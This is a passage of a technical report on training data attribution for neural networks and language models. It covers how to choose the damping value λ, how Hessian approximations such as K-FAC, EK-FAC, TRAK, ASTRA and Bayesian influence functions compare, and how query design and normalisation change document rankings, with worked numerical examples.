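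TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when λ was too small, and their LDS dropped noticeably when λ did not suit the problem. EK-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value. On CIFAR-2, TRAK compressed the gradients of 5,000 images to 32,768 numbers each, which leaves at least 27,768 directions with no curvature. In exact arithmetic, the training gradients have no component in those directions, but rounding errors have one, and a tiny λ magnifies it enormously. These magnified errors would also help explain why Mlodozeniec and colleagues got much worse results from TRAK when they stored numbers at half precision. EK-FAC builds its matrix from two small factors for each layer, which largely avoids the problem of directions with no curvature.

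A team using EK-FAC may therefore have more room for error in setting λ than one using TRAK. The diffusion results don't prove that λ has no effect on EK-FAC's rankings, because two values of λ could give a similar LDS but different top-ranked documents.

### Defaults, rules and tuning

The simplest way to choose λ is to copy a default. The first five rows below give the values that Wang and colleagues took from the original papers, and the sixth comes from Mlodozeniec and colleagues. The last row is from *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), which extends influence functions to groups of training examples.

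| Method | Default λ |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0 |
| Influence functions, exact inverse for the last layer | 0.00001 |
| Influence functions with LiSSA | 0.001 |
| LoGra | 0.001 |
| Influence functions with conjugate gradient | 0.01 |
| EK-FAC, diffusion models | 0.00000001 |
| EK-FAC, small image classifiers | 0.01 |

The two EK-FAC defaults differ by a factor of a million, but they may both be reasonable, because λ has the same units as curvature. Multiplying the training loss by ten multiplies every μₖ by ten, so the same λ then damps the scores much less. A default that suits one model may have almost no effect in another, or may be so large that it reduces the score to a dot product.

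Tying λ to the curvatures solves the problem of units, because λ then scales with the loss. Grosse and colleagues set it separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue. The corresponding PBRF therefore penalises movement more heavily in some layers than in others.

The mean curvature depends on every direction in the layer, including those unrelated to the query. In the two-direction example, the mean is about 5 and the rule gives λ = 0.5, which puts A first. Adding 98 directions with a curvature of 0.01, in which the query and both documents have no gradient, lowers the mean to 0.11 and λ to 0.011. B then leads by 0.48 to 0.10, even though the query and documents are unchanged.

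A third approach derives λ from the training run. SOURCE, the coarser form of unrolled differentiation, divides training into segments and treats K steps at an average learning rate of η roughly as an inverse with damping 1/(ηK), so 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would give λ = 0.01. This gives λ a meaning outside the curvature matrix. Longer training gives a smaller λ because the parameters can move further along flat directions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* also uses the value implied by SOURCE for its influence functions, to make the methods comparable.

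Teams that can retrain models can tune λ by calculating the LDS for several values and keeping the best. They can use the same retrained models for every value, since λ doesn't affect the models' outputs. But training 50 models, as Wang and colleagues did, or 500, as in the diffusion benchmarks, is infeasible for anyone studying the pretraining of a large model. Tuning also inflates a method's score if the team reports it on the benchmark used for tuning. Mlodozeniec and colleagues address this by reporting the LDS for both the best and the default λ.

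Testing scores against the PBRF cannot replace tuning, because a close match at one λ gives no reason to prefer that value to another.

Some methods that avoid the inverse Hessian still require choosing a damping value. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian version of influence functions, which samples many parameter settings and measures how the loss on the document varies with the loss on the query. The estimator needs its own damping term to keep the samples near a particular checkpoint.

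### Choosing λ without retraining

Wang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a λ that does well on the LDS without retraining any models. They replaced the LDS's rank correlation with a Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size, because the Pearson correlation can be differentiated with respect to λ. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the derivative is positive when λ is just above zero, so a little damping is better than none. If the curve of correlation against λ has a single peak, as it often did in their sweeps, the best λ is where the derivative reaches zero.

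Locating that point exactly would take retraining. Wang and colleagues instead derived a condition that guarantees that the correlation is still rising. The condition compares two quantities, only one of which depends on retrained models. They kept the other, which they call the surrogate indicator:

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where tₘ = Σₖ μₖqₖ² / (μₖ + λ)ᵐ

Here the μₖ are the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix, which approximates the Hessian by averaging the product of each training gradient with its own transpose. The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the damped curvatures that matter to the query differ widely, and approaches 1 when λ is large enough to make them nearly equal. The procedure averages ξ over a set of queries for each candidate λ, then picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

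In the two-direction example, ξ reaches 0.5 when λ is about 0.135, and A ranks first. Wang and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked in their experiments, though the theory gives no reason to prefer it. They found that 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In the example, those thresholds give λ of about 0.11 and 0.165, and A still ranks first.

The experiments covered six settings: logistic regression on MNIST with and without projection, a small network on MNIST at two projection dimensions, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and a transformer trained on piano music. The chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. The procedure also worked for TRAK, although the theory covers only influence functions with the empirical Fisher matrix. Changing the subset size from half the data to a quarter or three-quarters altered the LDS but left the shape of its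 curve much the same.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect for someone ranking a language model's pretraining documents, because none of the six settings used a language model or EK-FAC. The proof that some damping helps assumes that the query's gradient is distributed across the eigenvectors much like the training gradients, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not always strictly hold. The assumption about gradients may fit poorly when the query is a dialogue written by a fine-tuned assistant and the model was trained mostly on web pages. The procedure is also designed to pick a λ that gives a high LDS, which sums scores over large random subsets, so that λ may not give the most accurate top ten.

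Its main advantage for reproduction is that a second team with the same model, data, queries and list of candidates should arrive at the same λ without relying on the first team's judgement.

### What to report about λ

Some papers do not state λ. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) carefully describes EK-FAC but says that its scores use the default settings of the software package Kronfluence for all remaining parameters. Anyone repeating the analysis has to know which version of the package was used, because the default may have changed since.

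To reproduce a reported λ, readers also need to know how the matrix it was added to is scaled, because software packages scale it differently. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add λ to a matrix averaged over the training examples, while the TRAK software adds it to the sum. With 50,000 training images, a λ of 0.0005 added to the sum is equivalent to 0.00000001 added to the average, so a team that copied the number but used the wrong convention would be off by a factor of 50,000.

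To let others repeat the calculation, a report should state:

- the value of λ, or the rule together with the values it produced for each layer
- the matrix that λ was added to, whether it was a sum or an average, and whether the gradients had already been projected
- the number of solver steps and their size, if the solver was iterative, since these add damping of their own
- the numerical precision
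- how the team chose λ, including the values it rejected and the benchmark it used.

A paper that publishes a ranking should also show how much the ranking depends on the damping value λ. For example, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* repeats its comparison with retrained models at five values from 0.005 to 0.1. A more direct check is to recompute the ranking with λ ten times smaller and ten times larger, and report each new list's top-k overlap with the original.

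Testing several damping values takes little extra computation with EK-FAC. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues stay the same, so each new λ only requires applying the curvature correction to the query gradient again. The team can treat the corrected gradients as separate queries and score them all in one pass over the documents, so the document gradients, which take the most computation, are computed only once. Suppose the original top ten shares only five documents with the top ten at ten times the damping. A second team that used the higher value and matched five of the original ten would then have reproduced the list as well as the original team's own pipeline does at that value.

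## Choosing a Hessian approximation

Practitioners usually add the damping term λ to an approximation of the Hessian. The common approximations can be roughly ordered, with each one saving more computation than the last by discarding more information about the curvature. Two teams that use the same model, data and damping can therefore still produce different rankings if they choose different approximations.

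### What each substitute discards

| Matrix | What it loses compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| Full Hessian | Nothing |
| Gauss-Newton matrix | Curvature in the network's own outputs |
| Block-diagonal Gauss-Newton | Interactions between layers |
| EK-FAC | Most interactions between weights within a layer |
| K-FAC | The measured curvature along each of EK-FAC's directions |
| Covariance of projected gradients | Everything outside a small set of directions |
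| Identity matrix | All curvature |

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) splits the Hessian of a model's loss into two parts, H = G + R. The Gauss-Newton matrix G captures the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs, and R captures the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. R weights each output's curvature by the slope of the loss with respect to that output, so it is close to zero when the model fits every training example nearly perfectly. It is also small in very wide networks. A language model cannot predict every next word with certainty, so R may not approach zero even after long training.

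Whether dropping R is a mistake depends on the target quantity. The PBRF has the curvature of G by construction, so using G to estimate it loses no accuracy. Estimating how the minimum of the training loss would shift requires H. The further approximations from G to K-FAC introduce estimation error in both cases.

Block-diagonal methods keep the curvature within each layer and set the terms that link layers to zero. For a model with 12 equal layers, inverting each layer's block separately takes 144 times less computation than inverting the whole matrix. The discarded terms measure how similarly two layers' parameters change the model's outputs. Theoretical work suggests that these terms matter less when a model has many possible outputs, as a language model does when predicting the next word. But that work covers networks with one hidden layer, and Hong and colleagues found that the cross-layer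 share of the curvature grew strongly with depth.

### How K-FAC and EK-FAC work

Even one layer's block can be enormous. A layer in the smallest GPT-2 that turns 768 inputs into 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its block has about 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC shrinks the block by using the structure of the gradient. Let a be the layer's inputs and s the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, before the activation function. The gradient for each weight is one entry of a times one entry of s. The block is therefore

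E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ssᵀ] = A ⊗ S

E is an average over the training inputs, with target outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The approximation replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is exact if a and s are independent. A and S together have about 10 million entries in the GPT-2 example.

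The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so without damping the software only has to invert the two small matrices. With damping, it instead computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A and S. Each eigenvalue of the K-FAC matrix is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S, and the software divides by each product plus λ.

K-FAC can get the curvature wrong even for a layer with a single weight. Suppose the input a is 2 on half of the training data and 0 on the rest, and so is the gradient s, but not necessarily on the same half. The averages of a² and s² are both 2, so K-FAC multiplies them and gives a curvature of 4 whether or not the halves match. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 8 if a and s are nonzero on the same half and 0 if they are nonzero on opposite halves. K-FAC misses this difference because it averages a² and s² separately, which discards the information about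 which inputs occur with which gradients.

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one. It gets the right answer, 8 or 0, in the single-weight example. It can still be wrong when gradients along two of its directions are correlated. If the two gradient components are always equal, and both are 1 or −1, EK-FAC assigns a curvature of 1 to each direction. The true curvature is 2 for equal changes along both directions and 0 for equal and opposite changes. With λ = 0.01, opposite changes should get a weight of 100, but EK-FAC gives them about 1. A document whose gradient points that way could fall far down the ranking.

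Convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, require further assumptions about how gradients vary across positions. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* offers this as a reason EK-FAC does worse on convolutional networks.

### Compressing the gradients

TRAK and TrackStar compress each gradient g to a much shorter vector φ = Pg, where P is a projection matrix. The basic score is then

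score = φ(query)ᵀ (C + λI)⁻¹ φ(document)

where C is the average of φφᵀ over the training documents. C is small enough to invert directly. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, describe TrackStar as a refinement of TRAK that also rescales gradients using the optimiser's record of their squared size and adapts the Hessian approximation to the task. TrackStar's developers applied it to a model of 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of pretraining text without taking a sample. The price is storage, since the compressed gradients for C4, a large collection of web pages, take up as much as 87 terabytes.

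Kreer and colleagues place these methods below EK-FAC in fidelity, and TrackStar also had a lower LDS than EK-FAC in Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test. This order is only approximate, because when TRAK projects the gradient of the whole model at once, C keeps some of the interactions between layers that EK-FAC discards. C also uses gradients for the actual text, whereas G averages over the model's own predictions, so the two matrices can differ even without compression.

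The identity matrix requires the least computation because it reduces the influence estimate to the dot product of the two gradients. This is the heavy-damping limit described in the previous section.

### Iterative solvers and ASTRA

A team can avoid the structural errors of EK-FAC by solving for the corrected query gradient x = (G + λI)⁻¹q, where q is the query gradient. LiSSA does this by repeating

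x ← x − α[(G + λI)x − q]

where α is the step size. The software never has to store G, because it can calculate the product of G and a vector from a random batch of training data. Conjugate gradient, which chooses its step directions more carefully, usually needs fewer steps but copes badly with the noise from random batches.

LiSSA converges slowly in flat directions. In the two-direction example from the previous section, the curvatures are 10 and 0.01. With λ = 0.001, α has to be below about 0.1 to guarantee convergence. At α = 0.09 and starting from zero, the error falls below 1% after two steps in the steep direction, but only after about 4,650 in the flat one. Stopping sooner unintentionally adds damping. LiSSA also has to repeat the whole process for every query, whereas EK-FAC can reuse its factors.

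ASTRA combines the two approaches. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, which introduced it in July 2025, uses the EK-FAC matrix P to rescale each step:

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − q]

If ASTRA starts from zero with α = 1, its first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. The expression in square brackets is zero only at the solution for G, so errors in P affect how fast ASTRA converges but not the solution it reaches. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the two curvatures as 8 and 0.02, and the second is wrong by a factor of two. With α = 0.7, both errors fall below 1% within 11 steps.

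Random batches make real problems slower to solve, but ASTRA needed only 200 to 300 iterations per query in the reported comparisons. These covered two regression datasets, several image classifiers and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping, so the comparison isolates the quality of the solution. ASTRA had the higher LDS in almost every setting, and its score was often around 0.5.

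The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on part of CIFAR-10. When the developers averaged scores over several models trained with different random seeds, ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Averaging helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. On FashionMNIST, the benefit of a more accurate solution was much clearer after averaging, which suggests that randomness in training had obscured it.

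ASTRA was also easier to tune. The best step size for plain LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets, while 0.01 worked for ASTRA on all of them. A badly tuned solver can be worse than no curvature correction, which may help explain why some published comparisons found LiSSA less accurate than a plain dot product.

For a pretraining corpus, the extra iterations would take far less computation than the document gradients. But the evidence for language models is thin, because it comes from one small model and the scores covered only its MLP layers, which process each token separately.

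### Does a better approximation give better scores?

A closer match to the Hessian does not necessarily improve attribution, because the influence formula has other sources of error. Hong and colleagues tested each successive approximation from the full Hessian to K-FAC. They used the Digits dataset, which has 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels, and networks small enough that every matrix could be computed exactly. To calculate the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 models on each, which required about 5,000 retrainings for every combination of depth, width and training length.

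They used a pseudo-inverse instead of damping because the same λ would affect some matrices more than others. The pseudo-inverse inverts the curvature in each direction where its magnitude exceeds 0.0001 and ignores the other directions. For each approximate inverse Ĥ⁻¹, they took training gradients v and measured how far HĤ⁻¹v was from v, since the two would be equal if the inverse were perfect.

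At each step down the ladder, the approximation error generally rose and the LDS fell. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, each cell in the table gives a step's share of the total increase in error, followed by its share of the total drop in LDS.

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5%, 71.6% | 2.6%, 19.4% | 0.04%, 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 6.7%, 13.1% | 12.6%, 26.3% | 8.3%, 47.0% |
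| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 29.6%, −2.3% | 26.8%, 30.4% | 50.7%, 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2%, 17.6% | 58.1%, 24.0% | 41.0%, 39.2% |

Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC accounted for 41% to 60% of the added error. Because the two methods use the same directions, this error comes entirely from K-FAC's estimates of the curvature along them. EK-FAC avoids it with little more than one extra measurement per direction, so there is rarely a good reason to use K-FAC instead.

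The steps that added the most error did not always lower the LDS the most. After 10 epochs, switching from the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix added only 3.5% of the error but coincided with 72% of the lost LDS. The model still fitted the data poorly at that stage, so R was large. By 1,000 epochs R had shrunk, and the same switch lowered the LDS only a little. Using the Gauss-Newton matrix may therefore reduce the LDS more at an early checkpoint than in a finished model. The negative figure in the table means the LDS rose slightly when EK-FAC replaced the more exact block-diagonal matrix.

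Part of the mismatch may come from how the study measured error. If an approximation makes the curvature in some direction ten times too small, the inverse is ten times too large and its squared relative error is 81, but if the curvature is ten times too large, the squared relative error is only 0.81. Both mistakes distort that direction's weight in the score by a factor of ten, so a matrix with a low average error can still produce a poor ranking.

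In their abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the lost influence quality to the mismatch between K-FAC's eigenvalues and those of the better approximations. Their tables support the claim about error better than the claim about influence. Across the eight distinct combinations of depth, width and training length, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC was the largest source of error in six. It was the largest source of lost LDS in only two, and never accounted for more than half of the loss. Dropping the interactions between layers caused the largest loss of LDS in three combinations, including the longest training run. EK-FAC also drops those interactions, so its advantage over K-FAC does not make it a close substitute for G.

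Hong and colleagues caution that the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models, and they tested no convolutional networks or transformers. The LDS was also considerably uncertain for deep networks and short training runs, including the result at 10 epochs. They also did not vary the cut-off of 0.0001, which discards flat directions that may be informative, or repeat the comparison with damping. Heavy damping would make the choice of matrix matter less.

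### Sampling instead of inverting

Bayesian influence functions estimate influence without inverting a matrix. Kreer and colleagues start from the trained parameters and take many small training steps. Each step follows the gradient of a random batch, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back towards their starting point with strength γ. After each step, they record the loss on every candidate document and every query. The score is the covariance between the document's loss and the query's loss, so a document helps if the two losses tend to rise and fall together. Kreer and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the covariance because they measure the effect of adding weight to a document.

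Near a minimum with an invertible Hessian, the sampled parameters are approximately Gaussian, and their covariance matrix is the inverse of the damped Hessian. The leading term of the covariance that estimates influence is then the usual damped formula, with γ in place of λ. Kreer and colleagues sum the training losses, so their γ corresponds to n times the λ used with averaged losses.

In the one-parameter model, whose documents are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, sampling with γ = 0 gives a bell curve around θ = 3 with a variance of 1/3. For the query of 5, the covariances are −1.28, −0.61 and +2.06. The influence formula predicted changes of −1.33, −0.67 and +2 from removing each document. The covariances differ slightly because they depend on the curvature of the losses as well as their slopes.

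The sampler also has an inverse temperature, β, which multiplies the training loss. A lower β lets the parameters vary more. At β = 0.05, the covariances in the example become −4.4, +8.9 and +62.2, so document 2 changes from harmful to helpful even though the calculation is exact. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that β and γ help define the distribution being sampled, and that researchers do not yet have a rigorous way to choose them. Taking more samples reduces estimation error but does not show which β is right. A second team trying to reproduce the results needs β, γ, the step size, the number of samples and the number of early samples discarded.

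On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method's LDS matched EK-FAC's to within the margin of error, and both methods beat TRAK and the plain dot product. The Bayesian method's LDS on CIFAR-10 was also stable across a wide range of sampling settings. On Pythia-14M, a very small language model, EK-FAC did better than the Bayesian method. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

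They also found that EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the image task, but that the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest Pythia models, which have billions of parameters. The Pythia test ranked only 400 text sequences for 18 queries. The Bayesian method needs a pass over every candidate document for each of its 2,000 samples, so it suits a short list of candidates better than a whole corpus. They did not run a retraining test at that scale, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rankings were accurate.

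### How far the rankings diverge

Of the 12 methods that Schoenegger and Roth compared, four use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use separate text-embedding models and three use word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth made their 35 test models by fine-tuning seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

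The negligible correlation they found between curvature-corrected scores and plain gradient scores does not directly apply to EK-FAC. Their correction builds a damped matrix from each training gradient, inverts each matrix and averages the inverses. EK-FAC averages before inverting, which can give a very different answer. Suppose two training gradients have components of 0.1 and 10 along some direction, and the damping term λ is 1. Averaging the inverses gives that direction a weight of 0.5, whereas inverting the average gives about 0.02.

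Schoenegger and Roth's pairwise prediction test succeeded despite the negligible correlation, which they interpret as agreement on the relative importance of individual documents without agreement on the full ranking. But a full ranking is just the order of all its pairs, so for a single query, agreement on relative importance implies agreement on the full ranking.

How the test works and how the study averages its results probably explain this. Since the test counts a reversed order as predictable, two methods that agree on a fraction p of pairs get an accuracy of about p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on pairs, equals 2p − 1 when there are no ties. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore implies a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5.

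Suppose two methods agree on 75% of pairs for one query and 25% for another. The values of τ are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero, but the prediction test is 75% accurate on both queries. Something similar must have happened in the study if the average correlation was negligible. The accuracy between the curvature-corrected scores and gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser was 0.56 on a general instruction-tuning dataset and 11 to 20 points higher on the other four. On those four, τ would typically be about 0.3 to 0.5 in size, with positive and negative values cancelling out. A difference in sign convention between the methods could not produce this, because reversing every ranking would make the average strongly negative.

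Anyone comparing two pipelines should therefore report the correlation for each query as well as the average. An average near zero could mean that the lists are unrelated, or that they match for some queries and are reversed for others. A reversed list points to a specific problem to investigate, such as a direction that one pipeline weights far more heavily than the other.

Methods from different families agreed less than methods from the same family. Prediction accuracy was consistently above 0.75 within a family, but between families it exceeded 0.65 only for word overlap paired with text embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise anyone who wants a substitute that needs less compute to choose one from the same family as the original method.

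They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could use such comparisons to pick whichever method supports a desired claim about the data, even after other methods gave negative results. For instance, a developer accused of relying on an author's books could try several approximations and publish the ranking that places those books lowest. Schoenegger and Roth argue that their work reduces this risk by showing that a single family of methods may give an incomplete picture. The developer could guard against it better by committing to an approximation and its settings before computing any scores, and by publishing the list from a second approximation as well.

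## Choosing the queries and the rules for scoring documents

Damping and the Hessian approximation determine how a pipeline corrects a query gradient. Changing the query's text, the measured quantity or the set of prompts averaged together changes what that gradient measures, and therefore what the documents are ranked by. The rules for normalising, combining and sorting the scores can also change the order of the documents.

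### Averaging over prompts

Because the influence score is linear in the query gradient, averaging the gradients of several queries gives each document the average of its scores on the separate queries. The average can hide opposite effects. A document that scores 5 on one query and −5 on another averages 0, so it ranks below a document that scores 1 on both.

Queries with large gradients dominate a plain average of influence scores. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) made scores comparable between queries by dividing them by the information content of the answer (the negative log of the probability the model gave it). This cannot reorder the documents for a single query, but it would change each query's weight in an average.

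Ruis's team ranked five million pretraining documents for two language models, using 80 questions for each model. A document often had similar scores on questions that required the same calculation with different numbers, but document scores were uncorrelated for most pairs of factual questions. Averaging scores over questions about the slope of a line would therefore keep much of what their rankings have in common, but averaging over unrelated factual questions might produce a ranking that fits none of them well.

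### Subtracting a wrong answer

The loss on a correct answer depends on everything that makes the answer likely, including its topic and vocabulary. A contrastive query isolates one feature by subtracting the loss on a wrong answer that differs only in that feature. Each document's contrast is its score on the correct answer minus its score on the wrong answer.

Suppose the right sentence is "The boy hurt himself" and the wrong one is "The boy hurt herself". A document about injured boys might score 0.90 on the right sentence and 0.88 on the wrong one. A document about a man who taught himself to swim might score 0.40 and 0.10. The injury document ranks higher on the right sentence alone, but the swimming document ranks higher on the contrast, because subtracting the wrong sentence's score from the right one's gives 0.30 for the swimming document and 0.02 for the injury document.

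A document can also have a high contrast without supporting the right sentence. If it scores 0 on the right sentence and −0.5 on the wrong one, its contrast is 0.5 only because it makes the wrong sentence less likely. Publishing both scores lets readers tell these cases apart.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds a loss from the contrast. The margin m is the log-probability of a grammatical sentence minus that of an ungrammatical one, and the loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The gradient of this loss weights each pair of sentences by σ(−m), which is 0.73 for a pair the model gets wrong by a margin of 1 and 0.05 for a pair it gets right by a margin of 3. The ranking therefore gives more weight to pairs with low or negative margins. Since the weights depend on the model, the same pairs produce a slightly different query at another checkpoint.

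They trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked every sentence for 15 grammatical phenomena, averaging the loss over 307 to 462 pairs for each. For each phenomenon, they then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain it and retrained. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell by 3 to 44 percentage points more (median about 12) than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

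The selected sentences depended heavily on the query. Removing those selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. Phenomena from the same grammatical category shared only 11.7% of their selected sentences on average, twice the figure for phenomena from different categories. The retraining results are evidence that the selected sentences matter as a group, but Dai and colleagues caution that the results do not show that the scores predict the size of the effect.

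### Checking the lists against filtered training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions can find the training sentences from which a model learned something specific. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and removed every training sentence that their rules identified as having it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, and kept the queries that only the first model got right. For those queries, sentences with the property should rank near the top of the first model's influence ranking.

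The study used GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. It covered four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts about pairs of entities, such as a country and its capital. It compared K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity, which makes no curvature correction. The table covers the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. It shows the average share of the top ten sentences that had the property when sentences were ranked by contrast.

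| Property | Queries | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 69 | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| Negative polarity items ("not playing anymore") | 33 | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Question-word order ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("hurt himself") | 354 | 30% | 20% | 12% |

K-FAC did best on all four phenomena. Sindlinger's team describes gradient similarity as consistently the weakest method, but it did much better than TrackStar on question-word order. TrackStar did best on facts, although at most 35% of its top ten documents mentioned both entities for the model trained on a mixed corpus, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

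Every top-ten result from BM25, a simple word-matching method, contained a reflexive pronoun. This is an easy case for word matching because the right and wrong sentences differ only in the pronoun.

Some of the low figures may be due more to the test than to the methods. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question-word order found only 62% of the relevant sentences, so some sentences counted as misses may have had the property. The selection of factual queries is a bigger concern. On Wikipedia, answers about 261 facts went from right to wrong after filtering, but answers about 158 went from wrong to right. Sindlinger's team attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. If differences between the two training runs also contributed, some of the 261 facts may not have depended on the filtered sentences.

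A sentence without the property can still be influential. For grammar, many of the top-ranked sentences that lacked the full structure had part of it, as "the boy hurt his knee" does for "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten results on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. In Dai's experiment, sentences that contained the phenomenon made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential. In the five cases with enough sentences to compare, removing 60,000 influential sentences without the phenomenon did more damage than removing 60,000 random sentences with it.

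*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch in an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce that fact after one more training step. A team that judges a list by whether the documents look relevant may therefore prefer a method that is worse at measuring influence.

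Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, since most real queries have no matching wrong answer. This worked about as well as the contrast for quantifiers, question-word order and facts, but recovered far fewer relevant sentences for reflexives and negative polarity items. A published list based on a single answer could therefore miss the feature of interest, and readers couldn't tell this from the list.

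The study also shows that two rankings can do similarly well on a test and still differ. Grosse and colleagues save memory by compressing the corrected query gradients, whereas Sindlinger's team compress the document gradients. On a small set of 16 query pairs per phenomenon, the two methods' rankings of sentences with the property had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75, yet top-ten recovery differed by at most six percentage points. Adding the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC barely changed the ranking, even though it had removed much of the approximation error in Hong and colleagues' small networks.

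### Measuring a concept

Someone who wants to know why a model gives malicious advice may not care about the exact wording of one reply. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on a reply with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let a(x) be the activations, or internal values, of one layer when the model processes the text x, and let v be a direction in that layer associated with a trait such as "evil". The concept's strength is the dot product of v and a(x), and the gradient of this product replaces the query gradient in the influence formula.

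The formula predicts how the measured quantity changes when a document is removed, so a document that strengthens the trait gets a negative score. Kowal's team include a minus sign in their general formula but not in the version for concepts, so anyone repeating the work should check the sign in the code.

Researchers fine-tuned two language models on four datasets, each half benign and half harmful or wrong. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the models, and had another language model rate the results for the trait being studied. In every case, concept scores identified the examples to remove better than ordinary influence scores did. Both sets of scores used EK-FAC and differed only in the quantity measured, but their correlation was just 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets.

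One reply about taking revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept scores linked it to examples about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. The concept scores suited this evaluation because it rated the trait that the concept vector represents. Someone asking why the reply mentioned identity checks would need the loss on those words. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, the concept scores did better than ordinary influence scores when the team kept more than 10% of the data. When it kept very little, they did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error.

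To repeat a concept ranking, a second team needs the vector, the layer and the texts. The same direction may represent something else in a new model's activations, so *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), which traces concepts in image classifiers, trains a new probe (a small classifier that detects the concept) for each retrained model. The probe's training data then becomes part of the query.

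*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a set of training examples by how much removing them increases the model's uncertainty about a query. A document that made the model confident in a wrong answer could rank highly on this measure but count as harmful when scored by the loss on the right answer.

### Normalising the gradients

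Dividing each score by the size of the document's gradient (normalisation) stops documents with very large gradients from dominating a list, but it favours short texts. In their factual test, Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of K-FAC's top-ten results on Wikipedia were sentences without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

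A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose each word adds a gradient of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, and the query gradient, also of length 1, points equally towards "Buenos Aires" and "Argentina", each treated as one word. A four-word dateline that mentions only Buenos Aires has a dot product of 0.71 with the query. A 25-word sentence that mentions both has a dot product of 1.41, so it ranks first. Normalisation divides these scores by the lengths of the two documents' gradients, 2 and 5. The dateline then scores 0.35 and the sentence 0.28, so the dateline ranks first.

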